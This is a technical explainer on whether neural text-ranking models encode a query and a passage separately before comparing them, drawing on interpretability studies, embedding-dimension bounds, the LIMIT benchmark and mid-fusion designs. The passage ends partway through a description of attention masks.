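# Do neural networks encode two inputs first and compare them later, or do both at once?

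## What counts as encoding and what counts as comparing

Many neural networks take two inputs and determine how they relate. A search engine scores a passage against a query, a duplicate detector scores one question against another, and a language model acting as a judge picks the better of two answers. Such a network must encode each input, which means turning raw text into vectors that represent what the text is about, and compare the two, which means computing something that depends on how they fit together. Engineers can force the encoding to come first by keeping the inputs apart until the end. When the network processes both inputs together from the start, the design doesn't determine the order, and researchers have to look inside the trained network to find it. They have done so most closely in text retrieval.

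Take the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink" and a passage that begins "A macchiato is an espresso with a little foamed milk". Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, used one pretrained network, Google's BERT, on pairs like this in two ways. In one version BERT read the query alone and produced a vector, read the passage alone and produced another, and the score was the cosine of the angle between them. This is a bi-encoder. In the other version BERT read query and passage as a single sequence, and the score came from one vector that had had access to both. This is a cross-encoder. On MS MARCO, a collection of Bing search questions with answer passages, the joint version scored 0.337 on a measure that averages one over the rank of the first correct passage. The separate version scored 0.043, close to chance. (Bi-encoders trained specifically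 for retrieval later did far better, so the gap is no measure of what separate encoding can achieve.)

Qiao and colleagues also deleted single words from passages and measured how the joint network's score changed. A few words accounted for most of the score, and for the macchiato query they were "macchiato" and "coffee". So the joint network depends on words that the two texts share, but the deletions don't show at what point between input and score it detects the overlap.

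### The parts of a transformer that matter

BERT is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's tokenizer cuts "biking" into "bi" and "king". Each token gets a vector of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT and 1,024 in the large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of 12 or 24 layers, depending on the version. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

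The update has two parts. A feed-forward network works on each token's vector by itself, and attention moves information between tokens. Attention is therefore the only route by which the content of a query token can reach a passage token. Every layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For a receiving token j and each token i that it might read from, a head computes a score

s(j,i) = (W_Q x_j) · (W_K x_i) / √d

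where x_j and x_i are the two tokens' current vectors, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and d is the size of the small space in which the head works. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds to token j a weighted mix of what it extracts from the others. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the choice of where to read from is separable from what the head carries across. The score multiplies content from one token by content from another, so a single head in the very first layer can already respond to the fact that "macchiato" occurs in both texts.

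*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2021) describes the standard input to a cross-encoder. The sequence starts with a special token, [CLS], followed by the query, a separator [SEP], the passage and a second [SEP]. The network adds a vector to each token to mark which segment it belongs to. After the last layer, a small classifier computes the relevance score from the vector at [CLS], so information about the query and passage affects the score only if it reaches that position.

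In BERT, every token can attend to every other token. In decoder models, which include GPT and most chatbots, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a decoder processes answer A and then answer B, B cannot affect the vectors at A's tokens at any layer, but B's tokens can attend to A's at every layer. The architecture therefore guarantees the "encode first" picture only for A, and any comparison has to happen at B's tokens or later. If the order is reversed, B is the answer encoded independently.

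### A split that every function satisfies

The natural way to write "encode first, compare later" is

f(x,y) = g(a(x), b(y))

Here x and y are the inputs, a and b are encoders that each see one input, and g is the comparison. Lin and colleagues define retrieval with learned vectors in this form. *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general formula that adds an interaction function η(x,y), which extracts features directly from the pair. Without η, encoding and comparing are separate steps.

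Neither formula excludes any function as it stands. If a(x) = x and b(y) = y, so that the encoders just copy their inputs, and g is f itself, the equation holds for any f, and g can absorb η too. The equation can also hold for any f with encodings that scramble the text thoroughly, as long as the inputs can be recovered from them. Lin and colleagues require g to be lightweight because it could in principle be a full run of BERT, which would turn the supposed bi-encoder back into a cross-encoder.

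The split between encoding and comparing is meaningful only if something limits the encoders a and b or the comparison function g. One possible limit is on the size of the codes. If each text must fit in one vector of 768 numbers, for instance, a and b have to discard most of each text without using the other input to decide what to keep. A second is on the power of g, which might be allowed to compute only an inner product. A third fixes the layer at which information crosses between the inputs, so that a and b are the first k layers, run on each input alone, and g is everything above. Bi-encoders have the first two limits. Late-interaction models relax the limit on size by keeping a vector for every token, but still restrict g to a simple rule. Mid-fusion models have the third limit and leave g powerful.

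Nothing in a cross-encoder's design makes it obey any of them, so the question is whether training has produced a stage boundary, a layer before which the network only encodes the inputs and after which it only compares them. Showing that little information passes between the inputs in the early layers establishes only the first half of this. The later layers would also have to stop encoding the meaning of each text on its own, and a network could easily fail to meet that condition even if an engineer had kept the inputs apart for the first six layers.

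### Four events behind "the comparison stage"

People may mean any of four things by the layer where a network compares two inputs. It may be where information from one input reaches the other's tokens, so that swapping the query changes the vector at the passage token "espresso". It may be where some component detects a match, so that its behaviour depends on whether a particular query token and a particular passage token go together. It may be where the network gathers many such signals into a few positions. Or it may be where an observer could first recover the final score from an intermediate vector.

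A network can carry out one step of a comparison without the next. An attention head that copies the average query vector into every passage token delivers information without matching anything. A network can also detect matches in a dozen places and not combine them for many layers. Even when researchers can read a verdict from the network's internal state, the network may not use it. To test whether it does, they intervene, for example by activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another and measures the change in output.

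*How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues, 2026) tracks all four events in three trained cross-encoders. MiniLM is a small 12-layer network trained to imitate the attention patterns of a larger one. MonoBERT-base and MonoBERT-large are BERT models fine-tuned for ranking. The team estimated the main routes of information with attribution scores and learned masks. To find matching heads, they measured the strongest attention from each query token to any passage token, and from each passage token to any query token, then looked for heads where it was higher for relevant passages than for random ones. To see when the verdict became readable, they applied each network's own final classifier to the [CLS] vector at every layer. Layer numbers start at 0.

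| Event | MiniLM (12 layers) | MonoBERT-base (12 layers) | MonoBERT-large (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information crosses between inputs | early to middle layers | early to middle layers | early to middle layers |
| Heads detect matches | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | mostly 9 to 23 |
| Signals gather in query tokens | clearest at 8 and 9 | clearest at 9 and 10 | later layers |
| Signals move to [CLS] | last few layers | last few layers | last few layers |
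| Verdict readable at [CLS] | after about 7 | after about 3 | after about 18 |

The rows overlap heavily. In an earlier account by Zhan and colleagues, the query and passage first build up their own meanings without attending to each other. Vast and colleagues found information moving within each text and between the texts in the same layers, yet their discussion still lists "independent contextualization across the first layers" as the first step.

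MonoBERT-base is hard to describe with a single comparison layer. Its relevance prediction can be roughly read after layer 3, but matching heads remain active up to layer 10. When the team blocked all attention into [CLS], starting from the first layer and extending upwards, ranking quality held until the block reached the last few layers. The network evidently doesn't need the early prediction, because later layers supply the information again. Its "comparison stage" begins at layer 1, 3 or 9, depending on which event is taken as the start. The layer-3 figure is the least certain in the table, because the classifier was trained on final vectors and may be inaccurate on earlier ones.

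### The mixed difference

Separating delivery from matching calls for a measurement that ignores whatever each input contributes by itself. Take two queries, x and x', and two passages, y and y', run all four pairs, and compute

f(x,y) − f(x',y) − f(x,y') + f(x',y')

If f is the sum of a term that depends only on the query and a term that depends only on the passage, the terms cancel and this mixed difference is zero. Let x be the macchiato query and y a passage about coffee. Let x' be another MS MARCO query, "What shows was Sinbad on", and y' a passage about that comedian. Suppose an additive scorer gives x 1 point, x' 2 points, y 3 points and y' 5 points. A product scorer gives x the code 2, x' the code −1, y the code 3 and y' the code −2, then multiplies the query's code by the passage's.

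| Pair | Additive score | Product score |
|---|---|---|
| macchiato query, coffee passage | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Sinbad query, coffee passage | 2 + 3 = 5 | −1 × 3 = −3 |
| macchiato query, Sinbad passage | 1 + 5 = 6 | 2 × −2 = −4 |
| Sinbad query, Sinbad passage | 2 + 5 = 7 | −1 × −2 = 2 |
| Mixed difference | 4 − 5 − 6 + 7 = 0 | 6 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 15 |

The additive scorer scores the Sinbad passage higher for both queries. It may have learned which passages tend to be good, but it cannot account for how well a passage fits a particular query. The product scorer scores the right passage higher for each query. Its mixed difference factorises as (2 − (−1)) × (3 − (−2)) = 15, and the same holds for any inner product of two separately computed vectors.

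Several attribution methods for bi-encoders use the same arithmetic. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (2023) replaces x' and y' with reference inputs that score zero against everything. Three of the four terms are then zero, and the remaining one, the score itself, breaks down exactly into contributions from pairs of tokens. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends this to images and captions, using a black image and a string of padding tokens as references. Unlike the four-run calculation, both derivations require the two encoders to be strictly independent, so they cannot be applied unchanged to a cross-encoder.

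On the final score, however, the mixed difference cannot distinguish early comparison from late, since the product scorer is a pure bi-encoder and still gets 15. Finding where comparison happens requires applying the formula to activations, layer by layer, with f replaced by the vector at a chosen token. In a bi-encoder, the mixed difference is zero in every activation until the two vectors are combined. In a decoder, it is zero at all tokens of the first input. In a cross-encoder, a passage token whose vector changes with the query but has zero mixed difference has received information from the query but not yet combined it with anything. Attention scores are a good place to look for comparison. In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) propose that the score between a query token and a passage token is roughly a product of the two tokens'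 contents plus a constant that reflects the head's general tendency to attend across segments. The mixed difference removes the constant and keeps the product.

A zero for one set of four inputs proves little. An exact-match detector outputs zero for all four pairs if no pair shares a word, so the inputs must include a real match. A nonzero value can mislead just as easily, because several routine transformer operations are not additive.

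The simplest source of this problem is the function that converts the final score into a probability. Four additive scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2 have a mixed difference of zero. As probabilities they become 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the mixed difference becomes −0.08. Measuring the mixed difference on the scores, before they are converted, avoids the problem.

Normalisation is harder to avoid, because BERT rescales every token's vector twice per layer. Suppose a passage token's vector has two entries. The passage sets the first to 3 or −3, and the query sets the second to 4 or 0, so the two have not been compared. Scaling each vector to length one, a simplified form of what BERT does, turns the first entry into 0.6 or −0.6 under one query and 1 or −1 under the other. Its mixed difference is 0.6 − 1 + 0.6 − 1 = −0.8. This is nonzero only because a larger query entry makes the vector longer,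 so scaling shrinks the passage's entry more. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside in their analysis because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that variable scaling produces the mixed difference here.

Softmax has a similar effect on attention. Since the weights sum to one, a query token that attracts attention for any reason, even just because it is rare, lowers the weights between passage tokens. This effect can be large. Vast and colleagues set every attention weight into MiniLM's [CLS] token to zero after the softmax in all layers, except the weight from [CLS] to itself. The network kept around 80% of its ranking quality, and the remaining weight still depended on the hidden tokens' scores before the softmax. A mixed difference in activations therefore needs a baseline from inputs of the same length that share no content, and only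 the excess over that baseline counts towards a match.

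## Separate encoders: what two vectors made apart can decide

A bi-encoder always encodes the two inputs before it compares them. How much this late, simple comparison can decide depends partly on the geometry of the vectors and partly on what the encoders learn.

### From two texts to one score

The network encodes each input separately, producing one vector per token. A pooling step then reduces each input's vectors to a single one, usually by averaging them or by keeping only the one at [CLS]. The score is the dot product of the two pooled vectors, or their cosine, which is the dot product after scaling both to length one. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) is an early and influential example. Researchers had been pooling BERT's outputs without fine-tuning it first. Sentence-BERT fine-tuned two copies of BERT with shared weights so that the pooled vectors would be useful for comparison. The design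 suits search engines, which can compute the vectors of millions of passages in advance and run the network only on each new query.

Training is usually contrastive. Each query in a batch comes with its correct passage p⁺, and the passages that belong to other queries serve as wrong answers. The loss for query q is

−log [ exp(s(q,p⁺)/τ) / Σ_p exp(s(q,p)/τ) ]

where s is the score, the sum runs over all passages in the batch, and τ is a small number called the temperature. With τ = 0.05, a correct passage whose cosine is 0.2 higher than a wrong one's counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much in the sum. The loss depends on both texts, so training fits the encoders to each other even though each reads only one text.

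### Rank, order and margin

The dot products of n queries with n passages form an n × n table. If the vectors have d entries, the table is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. In the simplest matching task, each of n texts matches only itself, so the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its rank is n, so reproducing it exactly takes n dimensions. A bi-encoder with 768 dimensions therefore cannot reproduce the table exactly for more than 768 texts, though it may still be able to tell them apart.

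Two dimensions are enough to detect identity among any number of texts, because a ranking needs only the right order. If n texts lie at equal distances around a circle of radius one, each has a cosine of 1 with itself and at most cos(360°/n) with any other, so a threshold between those values detects identity. But the margin between right and wrong answers is small. For n = 100, neighbours are 3.6° apart and the gap is 1 − cos 3.6°, about 0.002. For n = 1,000 it is about 0.00002. At a temperature of 0.05, a lead of 0.002 gives the right text only 1.04 times the weight of its neighbour, so contrastive training barely distinguishes them, and a small change in wording could reverse the order.

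Search is harder than detecting identity, since a query can have several correct documents and different queries can call for different combinations. If the table has +1 for every relevant document and −1 for every irrelevant one, its sign rank is the lowest rank of any table of real numbers with the same signs. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that the number of dimensions a bi-encoder needs is either this sign rank or one less. But if no query has more than k relevant documents, a construction that Alon, Frankl and Rödl published in 1985 keeps the sign rank low enough that about 2k dimensions are enough, however large the collection. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, put the figure at 2k for dot products and 2k + 1 for cosines.

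A small case shows how this can be. Let k = 2, number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To retrieve documents 2 and 4, start from the polynomial −(t−2)²(t−4)², which is zero at 2 and 4 and negative everywhere else. Multiplied out, it is 96t − 52t² + 12t³ − t⁴ − 64. The constant doesn't affect the order, so the query vector is (96, −52, 12, −1), and the dot products are:

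| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 | 64 | 63 | 64 | 55 | −3,415,040 |

The two wanted documents tie for first place. The same method retrieves any other pair from a collection of any size, and each further wanted document adds a squared factor and therefore two dimensions. The weakness is again the margin, because document 3 trails by one point and document 46 by more than three million. Scaling the vectors to length one makes the first gap tiny. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated the margin that the 1985 construction guarantees, and their formula gives about one hundred-millionth for 46 documents and k = 2. With no limit on dimensions, the gap could be as large as 0.73, according to Wang and colleagues' formula.

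What pushes d up, then, is the demand for arbitrary combinations of documents with a comfortable margin. Weller and colleagues reason as follows. Suppose every set of k documents must have a query vector that retrieves it, with right and wrong documents at least 2γ apart in score. The query vectors for two different sets must then be at least 2γ apart themselves, and only so many points with that spacing fit on a sphere. With C(n,k) for the number of sets, this gives

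d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Bangachev and colleagues found the exact rate of growth. The best possible margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and reaching it takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k). The number of dimensions therefore grows much faster with the size of the sets than with the size of the collection, which helps explain how vectors of about a thousand numbers can serve collections of millions.

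Weller and colleagues had also found experimentally that the number of dimensions needed depended greatly on the collection size. They optimised the vectors directly, without text or encoders, until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 18 dimensions, they could handle only 99 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated this with a sigmoid loss, which treats each query-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision. They needed close to the theoretical minimum of five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents. So the earlier limit came largely from the loss function, and the geometry allows many more documents for the same number of dimensions.

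### LIMIT, and why bi-encoders fail on it

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test trained models on combinations of documents. Its 50,000 documents are short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and its 1,000 queries have the form "who likes X". Exactly two profiles are correct for each query. The correct profiles all come from a pool of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the pool's 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version of the dataset contains only those 46 profiles. In the table, recall is the percentage of the correct documents that appear among the top results, and BEIR is a suite of varied search tasks that developers commonly use to compare models.

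| System | BEIR average | Recall in top 2, 46 documents | Recall in top 100, 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 56.4 | 54.3 | 18.9 |
| GritLM | 57.4 | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 62.7 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| E5-Mistral | 57.1 | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 55.2 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 62.8 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | – | 83.5 | 54.8 |
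| BM25 (counts shared words) | – | 97.8 | 93.6 |

The first six are bi-encoders. Choosing two of the 46 profiles at random would give a recall of 4.3, so they beat chance, but they mostly fail at a task that is trivial for a person. Their BEIR averages don't predict their scores on this task. BM25, a decades-old formula based on shared words, comes close to solving it because the query and profile use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the attributes in the small version's profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3 Embeddings' score by 39%.

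For the small version, Weller and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries jointly in one prompt, and it answered every query correctly. But Gemini is also far larger than most of the embedding models and generates its answer word by word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint reading.

LIMIT shows a failure of trained bi-encoders, but it does not show that their vectors are too short. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (2026) that LIMIT has k = 2, so five dimensions are enough to represent it. The models in the table have between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues accept in a revised version of their paper that the sign rank depends only on k, and their own optimised vectors fitted the 46-document version in 12 dimensions.

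Bi-encoders might do poorly on LIMIT because the material is unfamiliar, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated likes. The evidence from further training is mixed. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned a bi-encoder on similar queries about other attributes, and its recall in the top ten rose from almost nothing to at most 2.8%. Archish S and colleagues split LIMIT-like data at random into training and test queries, and a bi-encoder's recall rose from about 1% to about 40%, while a late-interaction model's rose from 40% to 98%. After this training, the bi-encoder's recall in the top 100 on MS MARCO fell by more than 40%, compared with about 1% for the late-interaction model.

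In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the document vectors and, for each query, searched directly for a vector that would score the correct documents above all others. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, even when the small network DistilBERT had encoded them. Actual query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. The search used the correct answers, which an encoder doesn't have, so its results are a generous upper limit for an encoder. Still, they show that a good query vector usually exists for the document vectors.

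The encoders' trouble is with new queries. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions that often share few words with their answers, two fine-tuned bi-encoders averaged recalls of 0.957 and 0.982 on the training queries but 0.148 and 0.245 on others. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly and reached 0.068 on the rest, although it had seen every correct document during training. A fine-tuned late-interaction model reached 0.998. (The 0.068 counts only the top two results, so it is not directly comparable with the 40% that Archish S and colleagues report for the top ten.)

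Wikum and colleagues also proved that learning a query encoder can be hard in principle. In their artificial task, each document has a binary code. Each digit of the code to be retrieved depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from that digit's hidden list, so changing one word can move the query vector far away. A small network can compute the right vector, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to find that network. Gradient descent behaves like such a learner under certain conditions. A learner that uses individual examples could recover the hidden lists quickly by solving linear equations. Real queries may not resemble this task, so the proof shows only that good geometry in the vector space doesn't guarantee that an encoder can be learned.

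### Enlarging the comparison

Late interaction skips the pooling. ColBERT, which Khattab and Zaharia introduced in 2020, compares the token vectors by a rule called MaxSim:

score = Σ_i max_j (q_i · p_j)

For each query token i, the model finds the most similar passage token j, and the score is the sum of these highest similarities. Suppose the query has the tokens "macchiato" and "drink", the passage has "macchiato", "espresso" and "milk", and the dot products are as follows.

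| | macchiato | espresso | milk | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macchiato | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| drink | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The MaxSim score is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5. A bi-encoder that averages the same token vectors would produce the mean of all six entries, about 0.52, because the dot product of two averages is the average of the dot products. The exact match on "macchiato" is then one of six equally weighted entries, and a longer passage would reduce its weight further.

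Dilution matters a lot on LIMIT, where each profile lists 48 attributes. If each attribute has a random direction in 256 dimensions, and a profile's vector is the sum of its attributes scaled to length one, then a query for one attribute has an expected cosine of 1/√48, about 0.14, with a profile that contains it. Unrelated vectors typically have cosines of around 0.06 in either direction, so about 1% of irrelevant profiles would exceed 0.14 by chance, or roughly 500 out of 50,000. With MaxSim, the correct attribute scores 1, while the highest of the 2.4 million chance similarities would be around 0.3. In a similar toy model, Archish S and colleagues derived that the chance of an irrelevant document with ℓ attributes beating a relevant one falls roughly as exp(−c·d/ℓ) for single vectors and exp(−c·d/log ℓ) for multiple vectors, where d is the number of dimensions and c is a constant.

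*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) shows that a bi-encoder cannot, in general, replace a document's m vectors of d numbers each with a single vector of about m × d numbers. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) cites a construction in which a single vector needs at least (ε²m)^(c/ε) dimensions to approximate the MaxSim scores with an error parameter of ε, for some constant c. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) gives an exponential separation between the two designs. These results concern the worst case. They don't contradict the 2k + 1 bound, which is small only when few documents are relevant and doesn't require the scores themselves to be right.

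One weakness of MaxSim is that it adds every query token's best match to the total, whether or not the token matters. *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that ColBERT-v2, a later version, fails badly on queries from a tip-of-the-tongue task, in which people describe something whose name they can't recall. These queries average 121 words, compared with about six in ordinary factual search. Fine-tuning on the task lowered its score by a further 29%. To do well, the encoder would have to give words such as "maybe" a vector close to zero without knowing which passage the query will be compared with.

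Poly-encoders add less to the comparison. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) encode one input as a small fixed number of vectors and the other, the candidate, as a single vector. The candidate's vector then attends over the first input's vectors and mixes them according to how well they fit it. The score is the dot product of the candidate's vector with this mixture. If the candidate's dot products with two such vectors are 2 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the score is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. An ordinary average would give 1. The candidate thus affects which part of the other input counts, which is fixed in advance in a plain bi-encoder. Humeau and colleagues found poly-encoders more accurate than bi-encoders and faster than cross-encoders. The mixing is a single step after both inputs are encoded, whereas mid-fusion networks process the inputs jointly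 for several layers.

### Explaining a dot product takes pairs

Many methods for explaining a network's output assign a share of it to each input word. This doesn't work for a dot product, because the score comes from pairs of words, one from each input. Suppose "macchiato" contributes 2 to one entry of the query vector, "espresso" contributes 3 to the same entry of the passage vector, and nothing else affects the score. The score is 2 × 3 = 6. Removing either word lowers it to 0, so each word appears to be responsible for all 6 points, and the shares add up to 12.

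If the encoders only added up word vectors, each word pair's contribution to the similarity score would be the dot product of its two vectors. Real encoders are nonlinear, so finding these contributions requires tracing the score back through their layers. BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), starts at the dot product and passes relevance from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below until it reaches pairs of input features. According to a survey, *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), this can be done separately for each encoder, by tracing each entry of its output vector back to the input to get a matrix, and then multiplying the two matrices. The integrated-Jacobian method in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* also multiplies two matrices, but it builds them by averaging derivatives along a path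 from a reference input to the real one. In a pilot study with sentence encoders, a few token pairs could dominate the score, and nouns and verbs received most of the weight, but accurate predictions required most of the tokens.

The result is a grid of query words against passage words. It divides up a single dot product after the encoders have processed each text alone, though it can look like a record of the network matching words one by one. A clear word-to-word pattern in an attribution map is therefore no evidence that a network compared words while encoding.

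### Heads that match words within one text

Attention heads can mislead in the same way. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) studied how TAS-B registers that a passage uses a query word often. TAS-B is a bi-encoder with six layers of 12 heads that represents each text by its [CLS] vector. For a query such as "average snowfall nyc", they made two versions of each passage, one with "snowfall" added at the end and one with a filler such as "a" to keep the length equal. The extra "snowfall" raises the score. They patched activations from the "snowfall" run into the filler run and measured how much of the rise came back.

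Copying the outputs of just four heads, one in each of layers 0 to 3, restored more than the whole rise. In the heads in layers 0 and 1, the added word attends mainly to other occurrences of the same word in the passage. The heads in layers 2 and 3 don't follow this pattern, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads build on what the first two write to the residual stream. The information reaches [CLS] in layers 4 and 5.

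The finding has limits. Chen and colleagues selected the 100 queries whose scores changed most when the passages were altered. When they removed query words instead of adding one, no individual head stood out. However, *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) reproduced most of the key experiments and found that some of the word-frequency mechanisms also appear with Spanish and Chinese texts.

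A head that links identical words might be matching the query to the passage in a cross-encoder, but not in TAS-B, whose passage encoder never receives the query. The heads link "snowfall" to "snowfall" whatever the query is about. They had a strong effect on the passages that ranked highest for a query and almost none on those that ranked lowest. This difference doesn't show that the heads are sensitive to relevance, because they can respond only to the passage itself, perhaps to how far the rest of it concerns the added word. Patching them changes the relevance score because the score comes from a dot product with the query several layers later. The experiment therefore shows where the passage encoder prepares information for the comparison. In a network whose inputs share a sequence, the same result would leave open whether a head was preparing a comparison or carrying one out.

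## Training networks whose inputs meet only after some layers

A bi-encoder processes its two inputs separately in every layer, while a cross-encoder lets them interact from the first layer. A mid-fusion network processes each input alone for the first ℓ layers and both together in the remaining layers. Researchers can train one such network for each value of ℓ to measure how late the inputs can meet before accuracy falls.

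Adding an attention mask turns a cross-encoder into a mid-fusion network. In the first ℓ layers, the mask sets the score s(j,i) to minus infinity whenever tokens j and i belong to different inputs, so softmax gives that link zero weight and spreads the weight over the remaining links. Nothing else changes, so the network can start from the usual pretrained weights and adapt to the mask during fine-tuning. Most researchers built these networks for speed, because a search engine can run a document through the first ℓ layers in advance, as it does with a bi-encoder.

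### Early designs

MacAvaney, Nardini and colleagues (2020) called their version PreTTR in *Efficient Document Re-Ranking for Transformers by Precomputing Term Representations*. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT with every value of ℓ from 1 to 11 and tested it on two collections. WebTrack 2012 has 50 queries over 50 million web pages, and Robust04 has 249 queries over 528,000 news articles. P@20 is the share of relevant documents among the top 20. ERR@20 and nDCG@20 are also higher when highly relevant documents rank above slightly relevant ones.

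| Separate layers | WebTrack P@20 | WebTrack ERR@20 | Robust04 P@20 | Robust04 nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmasked) | 0.346 | 0.277 | 0.378 | 0.436 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.227 | 0.386 | 0.439 |
| 6 | 0.327 | 0.256 | 0.366 | 0.416 |
| 8 | 0.314 | 0.234 | 0.364 | 0.412 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.230 | 0.358 | 0.404 |
| 11 | 0.338 | 0.194 | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| BM25, no network | 0.237 | 0.142 | 0.312 | 0.414 |

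Keeping the inputs separate for ten layers makes no statistically significant difference to P@20 on either collection. This is limited evidence that P@20 is unaffected, because with 50 queries even the 18% fall in ERR@20 at three separate layers isn't significant. On Robust04, nDCG@20 declines steadily as more layers are kept separate, and with seven or more the network no longer beats BM25. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that a few joint layers are enough to recognise relevant documents, but that distinguishing finer degrees of relevance takes more.

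When PreTTR has 11 separate layers, only one joint layer is left. The score is computed from the [CLS] vector, so only attention from [CLS] matters in that layer. PreTTR encodes [CLS] together with the query, so this one vector has to represent the whole query when it attends to the document's tokens, which contain no information from the query. This is close to how a poly-encoder works. On WebTrack, PreTTR with one joint layer matches the full network's P@20 and reranks 100 documents 42 times as fast, but on Robust04 it falls below BM25. MacAvaney and colleagues attribute the difference to query length, which averages 2.0 tokens on WebTrack and 2.7 on Robust04, but they didn't test this explanation.

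*DeFormer* (Cao, Trivedi and colleagues, 2020) applied the same mask to question answering and sentence pairs. With nine separate layers and three joint ones, the base BERT model lost 1.4 points on SQuAD, which asks for the answer to a question in a passage. It lost 1.8 points on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and only 0.2 on deciding whether two questions from the site Quora are duplicates. When the team varied ℓ on SQuAD, the loss was negligible up to layer 3 of 12 in the base model and layer 13 of 24 in the large one. It then grew slowly until the last layers before the output, where it rose steeply. The base model lost 1.4 points on SQuAD when trained to imitate the outputs and upper-layer vectors of an unmasked network, and 2.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. A later study, *LAIT* (2023), reports high accuracy on ten datasets from a similar conversion of Google's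 T5 model.

Gao, Dai and Callan (2020), in *Modularized Transfomer-based Ranking Framework*, hypothesized that an ordinary reranker encodes and compares its inputs at the same time. Their alternative, MORES, assigns the two jobs to separate modules. One encoder processes the document, another processes the query, and a few "interaction blocks" then compare the two. In each block, the query's tokens attend to the document's tokens and then to each other, while the document's vectors stay fixed. On MS MARCO, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.353 for an ordinary BERT reranker, 0.333 for MORES with one block and 0.346 with two. Further blocks didn't help. MORES has about twice as many parameters as BERT because its document encoder is a full copy of BERT, so the comparison isn't between networks of equal size.

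Letting two inputs meet only in later layers prevents the network from comparing them earlier, but it doesn't prevent the network from encoding them further after they meet. Gao and colleagues give a possible example, in which the query is "what is paranoid sc" and the document is about paranoid schizophrenia. In the first interaction block, "sc" attends broadly across the document, and in the second it attends to "schizophrenia". They interpret the first step as working out what "sc" means and the second as matching. On that reading, the network is still encoding the query after its designers meant encoding to end, though the evidence is a single attention map.

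### The four masks of MICE

In *MICE* ("minimal interaction cross-encoders"), Vast, Soulier and colleagues (2026) went further than a single cut between the inputs. They removed one kind of attention link after another, in an order based on earlier studies that suggested which links trained rerankers could do without. Each new mask also blocks the links blocked by the previous masks, and the first three masks apply in every layer.

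- Mask 0 restricts the special tokens. The separators can no longer attend to [CLS], the query or the document, and no other token can attend to [CLS]. The query's tokens keep access to the first separator and the document's tokens to the second, because attention heads often put their weight on a separator when they have nothing useful to transfer.
- Mask 1 also stops [CLS] from attending to the document.
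- Mask 2 also stops the document's tokens from attending to the query.
- Mask 3 also stops the query's tokens from attending to the document, but only in the first ℓ layers.

Mask 3 keeps the query and document separate up to layer ℓ. After that, information can flow only from the document to the query's tokens, and from there to [CLS].

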